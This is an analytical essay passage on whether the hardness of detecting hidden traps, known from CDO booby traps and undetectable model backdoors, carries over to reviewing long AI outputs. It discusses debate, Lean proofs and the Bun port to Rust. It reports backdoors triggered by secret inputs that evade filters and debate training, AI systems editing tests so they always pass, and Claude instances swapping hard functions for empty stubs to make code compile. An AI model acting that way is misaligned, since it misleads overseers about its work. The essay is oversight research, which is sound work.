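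So even the crude $28,000 trap in the worked example, which anyone with a spreadsheet could find, might have got past the raters. Arora was right to press that criticism, but it is separate from the theorem's claim. If raters were missing traps that a simple program would catch, the remedy in 2007 was to publish the pools and run the program. Hard computation would have become the obstacle to finding traps only after that, and only for sellers with far larger portfolios.

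Ordinary modelling errors were also much larger than anything a seller could have hidden computationally at these sizes. Arora and colleagues cite a 1997 study suggesting that sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product can easily differ by 17 percent. In the worked portfolio, the two-derivative trap costs buyers 0.08 percent of the promised $425,000. Arora cautioned in a Princeton press account (Schultz 2009, *Financial instruments could be spiked with unfindable risks*) that "even if you have the right model it's not easy to price derivatives". Few buyers had the right model before 2008, and Arora and colleagues write in the working paper that the analyses blaming faulty models are probably correct.

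Another reader of the CITP post objected that lemon-loading could not hurt senior tranches, because every tranche of a CDO draws on the same pool and the junior one always takes losses first. Someone replied that the paper is about putting more lemons in some CDOs than in others, which can wipe out the junior tranche and cause losses in the senior one. The critic's own explanation of the crash, which requires no cherry-picking, is still persuasive. Banks built CDO-squareds out of other securities' junior tranches, and when mortgages fell together, all of those tranches failed at once.

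### What buyers can tell after the losses

Once the outcomes are known, lemon classes in which every loan defaulted reveal the trap, and so do the failed derivatives. In the worked example, about 166 trapped derivatives fail and only about 3 others do, so nearly all the failures belong to the trap. To keep the trap hidden, the bank must sell derivatives that often fail even when honestly made, which is awkward for a product sold as safe. Arora and colleagues put the risk of loss on even the most senior real tranches at around 1 percent, which would give about 25 honest failures among 2,500 derivatives.

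The bank can make lemon classes hard to identify by using the overlapping default rates mentioned earlier, 20 to 80 percent for good classes and 50 to 80 percent for lemons. If 2 percent of classes are lemons and a buyer sees a class in which 65 percent of loans defaulted, the chance that it is a lemon rises only to about 4 percent.

Theorem 10 of the working paper shows why such evidence may not help. The proof takes a portfolio in which the trap is hard to find, adds an equal number of new classes that all turned out well, gives each derivative some random loans from them, and shuffles. The result looks like a portfolio after the losses, with half its classes doing well and the other half, including all the lemons, doing badly. Anyone who could find the trap there could find it in the original portfolio by first adding the new classes. Theorem 11 extends this to default rates, provided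 that no rate is more than twice as likely for a lemon class as for a good one. The ranges above are exactly at that limit.

The blurring means the seller needs many more lemons. A lemon loan now defaults 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a good loan, so each lemon adds 0.15 expected defaults instead of 0.5. To raise a pool of 400 loans from 200 expected defaults to the limit of 230, the seller needs 200 lemons, half the pool. Making failure nearly certain used to take 120 lemons and now requires all 400 loans to be lemons. That makes k equal to 20, and no trap size works until each class has more than 400 loans.

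Fixing the limit at three standard deviations makes enough honest derivatives fail, but the working paper then puts the lemon cost at a small constant times n√D even without a trap. The trap adds about n√(N/M), which grows more slowly under the paper's assumptions. As portfolios become very large, a buyer with unlimited computing power would therefore avoid only a shrinking share of the loss.

These two theorems also prove less than some summaries suggest. According to the working paper, the trap's location is hidden in the cases they cover, but the fact that someone tampered is not. Yet the 2011 article describes the tampering as undetectable even afterwards, and the CITP post says that a buyer who had lost money could not prove it had occurred. For the ordinary model, that claim is a conjecture. In the version that was proved, a court might accept proof of tampering even if nobody could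 identify the trapped derivatives.

A commenter on Lipton's post asked whether buyers could pool their results and show that together they had received less than expected. Enough buyers could, but a shortfall alone would not prove that the bank had tampered with the derivatives, because bad luck, a bad economy or more lemons than expected would also lower the total.

### Abacus

The 2011 article opens with the best-known accusation of cherry-picking from these years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in April 2010 that Goldman Sachs had let Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that was betting against mortgages, help choose the assets for a CDO called Abacus 2007-AC1. The German bank IKB and the Dutch bank ABN Amro took the other side without knowing this, and lost almost $1 billion within months. Goldman settled that July for $550 million. It neither admitted nor denied the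 allegations but acknowledged that its marketing materials were incomplete.

Abacus was a single deal tied to 90 mortgage bonds, so there was no large collection of pools in which to hide a pattern. Investors could see which bonds were included. They lacked only the fact that the person who helped pick the bonds would profit if they failed. The difficulty was not computational, because even unlimited computation on the list of bonds could not have recovered that fact, though a single email could have revealed it.

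The SEC also alleged that Goldman misled ACA, the firm formally in charge of selecting the portfolio, into thinking that Paulson was investing in the riskiest slice. In DeMarzo's model, a seller who keeps that slice signals confidence in the assets. If the allegation was right, ACA received a false version of that signal. The proof leaves out this weakness, since its buyers can always see what the seller has kept.

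Abacus supports one assumption of the model, that informed parties will use what they know about bad assets against buyers. It is no evidence that anyone spread lemons across many pools in a pattern too complex to find. If anything, it counts slightly against that idea, because a seller who can profit by keeping quiet about one fact has little reason to build such a pattern. But the known cases are a biased sample, because tampering that worked as the theorem describes would be unlikely to reach a courtroom.

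### Testing for traps in the record

Arora and colleagues warn that their paper may be difficult to test empirically, because some traps might stay hidden after the losses and no public record of the trades exists. This is right for an outsider with public data, since a trap and a national fall in house prices would both cause heavy losses on senior tranches.

An investigator with a subpoena could detect tampering much more easily than a buyer, whose problem is hard only because he does not know which classes are lemons. Given the bank's list of loans it considered bad and the full list of its pools, the investigator only has to count the lemons in each pool. In the worked example, random assignment would put about 8 lemons in each pool, give or take 3, so a pool with 120 would be obvious.

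Some banks did have such information. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Clayton Holdings, a firm that banks hired to check samples of the loans they were buying, found that 28 percent of the loans it reviewed from January 2006 to June 2007 fell short of the lenders' guidelines. The banks accepted 39 percent of those anyway. Checking whether a bank spread these loans evenly across its pools or concentrated them in particular ones could confirm or refute the mechanism for that bank. David Parkes asked in *Complex Financial Products* whether sellers were packaging booby-trapped CDOs, and nobody seems to have published a count that would answer his question.

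## Whether the hardness results apply to long outputs of AI systems

None of the theorems so far concerns a research report or a program that an AI system has written. They concern pools of loans and neural networks, and the proofs draw on features of those products:

| Feature | Derivatives | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has private knowledge | Which loan classes are lemons | The backdoor key |
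| The maker has a reason to use it | Buyers overpay for bad loans | Customers pay for altered answers |
| Everyone agrees what honest work looks like | Random pooling | A fixed training method and true random numbers |
| The defect is spread over many parts | Lemons in many pools | A faint pattern across the random weights |
| The checker has no certificate | No simple proof that a portfolio lacks a trap | No evidence of where the random numbers came from |

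Long work by an AI system has some of these features and lacks others.

### What an AI system shares with a dishonest seller

The problem of private knowledge readily applies to long AI outputs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a social science study, calculates results for hundreds of subgroups and writes up only the most surprising one. If the agent made 200 comparisons in data with no real effects, about 10 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, and the reader would see one of them. As in the Abacus deal, the reader would lack information that no amount of computing power could recover from the finished report, in this case the other 199 results.

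But an AI system may be less able than a bank to keep such a fact secret. Its operator can often read its working notes and give them to a second copy of the same model. In comments on his and Brown-Cohen's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Geoffrey Irving argued that an AI system should not be able to hide things from a similar one that can see its reasoning or its context. He added that the argument no longer holds if the first system is much stronger than the second or very different from it. The argument also seems doubtful if the notes leave out much of the information the first system has.

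An AI system has a weaker motive to plant hidden defects than a seller of derivatives does. It doesn't earn money from errors in its work, though its training may reward work that only looks finished. Li and colleagues note that when developers make small mistakes in setting up a software training environment, AI systems often learn to cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. A system with that habit has a reason to disguise its shortcuts. But arranging defects in a pattern that no efficient search can find is much harder, and anyone who looks at edited tests can see what happened. A person who controls the system could supply both a stronger motive and a secret key.

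Honest work is also hard to define, since two good reports on the same question may share almost no sentences. A language model provides a sort of definition, because it draws each word at random from probabilities it calculates. For a given model and prompt, the honest distribution is whatever those draws would produce. But that distribution includes reports with mistakes, so a reader who knows that a model wrote a report in the ordinary way still doesn't know whether the report is right. By contrast, a buyer who knows that a bank pooled its loans at random knows that the lemons can do little damage. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there can be language models whose harmful outputs no efficient outside filter can tell from safe ones.

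Certificates give a checker of AI output the greatest advantage over a buyer of derivatives. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that research on scalable oversight, which asks how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, generally assumes that solutions can be certified in some way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to a person reviewing one model's answer. The person accepts the answer only on the basis of checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model said earlier in the conversation. If that chance is at most one half, a false claim passes ten such checks less than once in 1,000 times. A buyer of derivatives has no such check. Whether a checker of AI output has one depends on the kind of work, and in particular on whether a defect shows up in any one place.

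### Tedious checks and intractable ones

Suppose a report consists of 10,000 steps, and one of them contains a mistake that any careful reader of that step would notice. Carefully reading 500 steps at random gives a 5 percent chance of finding it, and reading every step is certain to find it. Reading every step is tedious but tractable, since at ten minutes a step it takes about 1,670 hours, which is ten months of work for one person or one month for ten people.

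Mistakes of this kind are easier to catch when they are spread over the report. If 60 steps are wrong, someone who reads 500 steps chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of reading at least one of them.

In a booby trap, by contrast, each loan looks like any other and only the combination is suspicious. The equivalent in a report would be steps that each pass inspection alone but cannot all be right together. For example, one step in a program might store a distance in miles while another reads it as kilometers. A reader who checked 500 random steps would see both only 0.25 percent of the time, and even then might not notice the conflict.

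An output with 10,000 steps has about 50 million pairs of steps and 170 billion triples. A computer that could compare 1,000 combinations a second would finish the pairs in 14 hours and the triples in about five years. With 1,000 such computers, the triples would take two days. There are about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten steps, and a billion computers, each checking a billion sets a second, would need nearly 90 million years to check them all.

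These figures describe the slowest way to search, and there is often a faster one. If the 10,000 steps are entries in a budget, each of them plausible, and the stated total is wrong, the mistake involves all 10,000 entries, but adding them up reveals it almost instantly. Programs also have structure that helps. If each step uses the results of five others, a checker has only 50,000 links to examine, and would probably find the mismatch between miles and kilometers by following them.

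A defect is intractable if no efficient method can find it. The conjectures behind the theorems cover only particular random objects, such as a graph with a planted dense subgraph. Finding faults in arbitrary programs is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases. Nobody has shown that the defects in real reports and programs are more like planted subgraphs than like a wrong total, which can be found by redoing the sum.

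### Defects that wait for a key

A wrong conclusion in a report harms anyone who relies on it, much as a derivative that has been tampered with harms whoever holds it. A faulty program can harm its users in the same way, but a program can also contain a flaw that stays inactive until someone supplies a secret input. Tests on ordinary inputs would miss that flaw, as the bank's tests miss Snoogle's backdoor.

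The 2022 signature construction also works for programs almost unchanged, because the proof of black-box undetectability doesn't depend on the original function being a classifier. But a client who commissions software normally gets the source code, where a reader could find the signature check. Scrambling the code would hide the check, but few honest programmers deliver scrambled code, so the client would see at once that something was wrong.

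The theorems do not show that finding this kind of hidden flaw is infeasible in readable source code, where the practical obstacle is the number of lines to check.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that they converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, and that the change added just over a million lines. His account is unusually detailed, but he is an interested party because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

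Nobody could have read the result in 11 days. Bun now contains roughly 780,000 lines of Rust, which would take one person about two working years to read at 200 lines an hour. Sumner relied on tests and on reviews by other instances of Claude, and also compared much of the old and new code himself. At least two instances reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. This is nearly the opposite of Irving's condition that the reviewer should see what the author sees. Sumner withheld the reasoning because an author aims to get its code accepted, and its reasoning might persuade the reviewer. But a reviewer who doesn't see the reasoning is also less likely to notice that the author knew about a problem.

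The reviewers caught some defects that no single line would have revealed. In one case, the code passed memory to an outside library, but Rust would have freed it before the library finished using it. The code compiled and looked plausible. Earlier in the port, some instances had made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed that the workarounds came with suspiciously long comments, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

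Bun's tests were a better check than most AI output gets. The team already used them for the Zig version, and they run on either version because they are written in a third language, TypeScript. The port passed more than a million assertions (statements about what the program should do) on each of three operating systems. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were running. This is strong evidence that the port behaves like the original in the situations the tests cover.

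It could not establish how the port behaves elsewhere, and the port turned out to contain 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs a calculation inside an assertion, but the Rust command used in the port removes the whole assertion, including the calculation, from the version that users receive. One such calculation updated a list that Bun needs for reloading web pages during development, so reloading broke in some cases, although it worked in the developers' own version.

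Another regression came from the interaction of two pieces of code. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and a temporary value in the port made the blocks much smaller, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit, which triggered an old counting error and crashed Bun. The port had copied this error faithfully from the Zig version, where the higher limit had kept it practically out of reach. A reviewer who compared the faulty line with its original would have found no difference.

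The Rust compiler gives the team something closer to a certificate. It rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after freeing it or frees it twice, wherever in the program the conflicting lines are. It doesn't need to search through combinations, because each function must declare how it uses memory, and the compiler checks the functions against those declarations. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code, only about 27,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler does not check. The guarantee depends on those blocks being correct. The guarantee also covers only memory errors, so the compiler accepted the vanishing calculation.

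The port was easier to check than most long AI outputs because anyone could run the old and new programs on the same input and compare the results. A research report has no earlier version to match. The old program was still an imperfect specification, since the next release fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version.

Public use is a further test, since it tends to expose defects that affect ordinary users. On 19 July Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found that the Rust version appeared to be running on millions of devices inside Anthropic's Claude Code, though Bun had released it only in its preview channel. Wide use would probably not expose a flaw triggered only by a secret input, and neither would random testing. Since the port, Bun's team has run its parsers on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Even that many inputs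 would practically never include a secret of 128 random bits, like the one in the toy backdoor described earlier. This limit applies to testing in general, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with Bun.

### Errors that even the author cannot locate

The seller of derivatives knows where the lemons are, so an investigator with a subpoena could find them. But a long argument can be wrong without anybody knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), named this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had been testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. People played the AI systems in their tests. On physics questions, they found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

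A dishonest debater can rely on many claims that sound relevant but that he cannot prove or disprove himself. Some of them are false, and he doesn't know which. His opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. That reply doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In either case, nearly every step the judge checks will be right.

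Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have factors but has never been publicly factored. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has no prime factors. His opponent can prove that the conclusion is false, but to say which of the two claims is false, she would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If she could do that for any X, she could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. They found the physics arguments harder to dismiss, because honest arguments were also long. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each even with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to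 side with the honest debater.

Li and colleagues concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw in it. The argument must either be short enough to check in full or fail only when many of its steps are wrong. In one of their examples, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and an AI system lists two-thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers must be wrongly included. Checking one at random then has at least a 25 percent chance of exposing the error, and checking 20 has more than a 99 percent chance. In the other example, the system lists 50 papers out of 99, so a single wrong one overturns the result and the checker has to read all 50.

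The difference grows when each paper's reliability depends on further claims of the same form. With three levels, a random path down through the claims has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching an error in the robust case, but the chance may be only 1 in 125,000 in the fragile one. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it learns about the claims only by asking for human judgments. Their bound is on the number of questions a checker must ask, so it doesn't depend on a hardness conjecture. The bound might not apply to a method that used the internal structure of the judgments.

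An argument is most fragile when every step must be right. If each of 10,000 steps independently had a 99.99 percent chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only 37 percent of the time. Mathematical proofs have this form, and errors in them can go unnoticed for a long time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for debate that reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. An early version had an error in its main theorem because it defined robustness in terms of the wrong kind of probability. Three other researchers, now co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof.

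Software can have the same problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a proposed change to a program that puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function. The code is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer cannot be sure where they are. Its author probably can't either, so asking even an honest author would be useless.

It is unclear how common such cases are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation arose naturally in the 2020 experiments, and suspect that debaters will tend toward it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious in her 2025 comments on the post. She wrote that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, such as relying too little on independent lines of evidence. She also thought that the new rules did not solve her original examples. Both views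 are compatible with the evidence, which comes mostly from people debating a small number of physics questions.

### A missing guarantee and an unknown rate

The theorems show that inspection carries no general guarantee, which matters even for work they do not cover. Someone who claims that a review process would catch any tampering in an AI system's output should be able to explain why. For example, the reviewers might be able to read the system's notes, each of the defects in question might show up in a single step, or a compiler might rule them out. A careful review that finds nothing is not enough, because a careful buyer could also inspect a large enough trapped portfolio and find nothing.

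The theorems assume a dishonest maker, so they don't show how often AI systems tamper with their work. They also don't cover errors that nobody planted. Accidental errors should usually be easier to find than planted ones, because a planter can choose the place where searching is hardest, while tests or users often run into accidental errors, as they did with Bun's regressions. The obfuscated arguments are an important exception, because the debaters did not know where the flaws were and could not find them.

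Only experiments can show how often this happens. Irving wrote in 2025 that follow-up studies of oversight had been too weak to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted studies in which well-trained judges work through each case in depth and a method counts as successful only if it finds the correct answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, and a method could do that while still missing most well-hidden errors.

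## Asking the AI system for evidence that can be checked

Someone who finds a flaw in a long piece of work can prove it by pointing to it. For example, anyone can confirm that a program crashes on a particular input by running it on that input. Proving that the program never crashes is harder, because a million runs without a crash leave every other input untested.

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. In NP, every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient checker can confirm, and in coNP every "no" has one. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an NP certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check without asking the author. For programs with a fixed time limit, "Does this program crash on some input?" is an NP question, and the certificate is an input that makes the program crash. If NP and coNP were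 the same class, every such program that never crashes would also have a short certificate showing that it never does. Most researchers think the classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

That would rule out certificates for some programs, but not all. Whoever produces a piece of work can choose a version for which evidence exists and provide that evidence with it. Zuckerman's fixed graph for derivatives is one example.

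### Answers that come with a proof

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Division confirms that 21 divides both. The claim that no larger number does is a claim of absence, but it has a short proof. Since 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21, any number that divides both must also divide 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The checker does a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't have to trust whoever found the 7 and the 3.

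In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to supply such pairs of numbers with its answers, for inputs up to 10,000. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer along with a proof that a fixed checking program accepts. The checking program has to reject wrong answers on every input, however powerful the system that produced them, while the model only has to succeed on most typical inputs.

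| What the model trained on | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none offered |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the checker accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In this experiment the checker never accepted a wrong answer, but most of the answers it rejected were also correct. With the 60.3 percent model, about 97 percent of the rejected answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. With the best model, about a third of the few rejected answers were wrong.

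A checker of this kind also protects against a backdoor even if nobody looks for one. A hidden trigger could make the model answer wrongly, but the checker would reject the answer. The bank that bought a loan classifier can't use this protection, because no program can confirm that an applicant deserves a loan. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for their task, and someone has to design a checker for each new task.

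### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, covers far more than arithmetic. The writer gives the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as a long series of small steps. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not the writer was honest. Unlike a booby trap, a false proof has to break a rule at some single step, and the kernel examines every step.

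In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that a 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

The next release was much larger and much less complete. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The independent panel of mathematicians it consulted on the release did not endorse the findings.

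OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other press accounts credit outside experts with finding the sign error. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

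Within a day, people had found errors in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, but that count excludes any errors not yet found. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that by late November about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 215 had no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

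Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. These failures do not affect whether a result with a Lean proof is correct, but they matter for results without one, because a model that sometimes writes convincing but wrong proofs will produce more of them the more problems it tries.

Reading the unformalized manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked another AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one result, and it called the result a serious hallucination, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). That opinion is weak evidence either way, because the system gave no proof of an error.

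Formalizing a proof can take the producer much less time than finding it. In September OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to find a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. If that ratio were typical, a Lean proof would add about a fifth to the producer's time and save every reader from checking the steps. It may not be typical, since many areas of research still lack the formal definitions that a Lean proof needs.

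### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the theorem mathematicians wanted. The two can differ for mundane reasons. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can become a different statement that is easier to prove. A theorem about objects that meet certain conditions is also automatically true if no object meets them.

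Because the kernel checks the proof, a person only has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. A dishonest producer could still hide a trick there, but in far fewer places. How much this helps depends on the field. A statement about whole numbers may fit on one line, while one in a newer area may depend on hundreds of lines of definitions that nobody has used before.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions in the literature. The mathematician who runs the list of problems explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Formal proofs of all ten solutions would have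 passed Lean's kernel, but the announcement would still have been false.

### Debate and the judge who checks one step

Much work has no formal statement. Whether a contract clause is clear, for example, depends on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a set of rules. This limits the use of interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the producer instead of reading a finished certificate. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that an interactive proof lets an efficient checker verify anything a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems form the class PSPACE, which contains both NP and coNP. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails for computations that consult a black box, and human judgment is a black box.

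In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei got around this by adding a second AI system that argues the other side. Suppose one debater defends an argument with 10,000 steps. It splits the argument into halves and claims that both are right, and its opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong. After 14 rounds of halving, one step is left, and a human judge checks only that step. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, even when the steps involve human judgment, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which half contains the mistake. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

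Doubly-efficient debate, the method in the 2023 paper, limits how much an honest debater has to compute. One debater writes out each step of its reasoning, and the other, which can redo the work, disputes a step it thinks is wrong. For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, each honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, and the judge needs on the order of S log T. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is, so a person reviewing a contract would read the same amount of text, a few sentences, whether the contract ran to 10 pages or 1,000. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

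This solves the problem only if the whole argument exists in a form that people could in principle check step by step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors used Lean to check their theorem on uncertain human judgments, but that confirms the mathematics, not that real AI systems meet the theorem's conditions. After training, no person takes part, and the user relies on the first system's answer as long as the second raises no objection. If both are copies of a model with a backdoor, a trigger in the question might make the first answer wrongly and keep the second from objecting.

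### Putting probabilities on the steps

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, one debater, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it into a few smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low and breaks it up in the same way. These steps repeat until they reach one small claim, which a person judges. When Alice is right about whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low, she earns points in proportion to the size of his error, and he loses the same number. The method does not require the full argument, and Bob never has to find the mistake in it.

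Suppose Alice splits a false answer into four claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the whole answer is certainly false and that each claim has a 0.25 probability of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.25. If she splits that claim the same way, his next estimate is off by about 0.06. Alice can't gain much, because she doesn't know which claim is false either.

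The theorem shows that Bob can always find numbers good enough for this with a limited multiple of Alice's computing power. The multiple includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 128 for two claims and about ten billion for ten, so Alice has to use small splits.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. When each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong, however the errors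 are related. A chain of 10,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10,000.

When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. That is a sensible way to fail, but the reward for honesty shrinks quickly. With three levels of splitting and a ρ of 4, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average of only 1/256 of a point per debate, while a single round can be worth a whole point. Trainers might need tens of thousands of debates to detect such a small average reward clearly.

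The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over typical questions. A system that lies only when a question contains a secret trigger would lose very little in training, because almost no training question would contain the trigger. So this kind of debate, unlike the checker for common divisors, does not protect against a backdoor in the system it trains.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the method assumes two equally able systems, one of which argues for the truth. They return to a single producer and show that a checker needs few human judgments if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong ones. If up to 5 percent of the judgments could be wrong without changing the conclusion, the checker has to make some constant multiple of 20 judgments, however many the whole argument used. In the most efficient version, the producer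 first commits to its questions and answers with a cryptographic tool so that it can't change them later, and computational hardness protects the checker. The requirement that the conclusion survive some wrong judgments can't be dropped entirely, because other researchers have proved that no such method works for every computation.

### Experiments on debate

The experiments have used much shorter material than the theorems are meant for. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI systems debated a reading-comprehension question in front of a judge who could not see the passage. With the debate, human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time and AI judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this and similar studies as positive signs.

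In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, including some whose prior beliefs made them skeptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10 percent more accurate than judges who heard one adviser. Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four oversight games and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to estimate how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, given the best number of intermediate overseers. The estimates were about 52 percent for a debate game and 10 percent for a game about backdoors in code.

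These results suggest that debate helps a judge who lacks information, but not that it catches a well-hidden flaw. Judges who were right 88 percent of the time still got about one verdict in eight wrong, even though the answer to each question was in a short text that both debaters could quote.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

Some claims that something is absent may have no short proof, but they may have a short explanation of why they are probably true. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to make this idea precise. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

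The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such an output. If the circuit behaved randomly, the chance that none of them did would be about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier that receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

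- for every circuit with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes the verifier accept; and
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The weaker version allows the verifier to accept some circuits that lack the property. The center hopes eventually to explain the behavior of trained neural networks in a similar way, and to use the explanations to flag unusual behavior and estimate the chance of rare failures.

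This would help a checker more against accidents than against sabotage. The second condition covers only random circuits, which usually have many offending inputs. It doesn't require the verifier to reject a backdoored circuit, meaning a highly structured one in which somebody has planted a single offending input.

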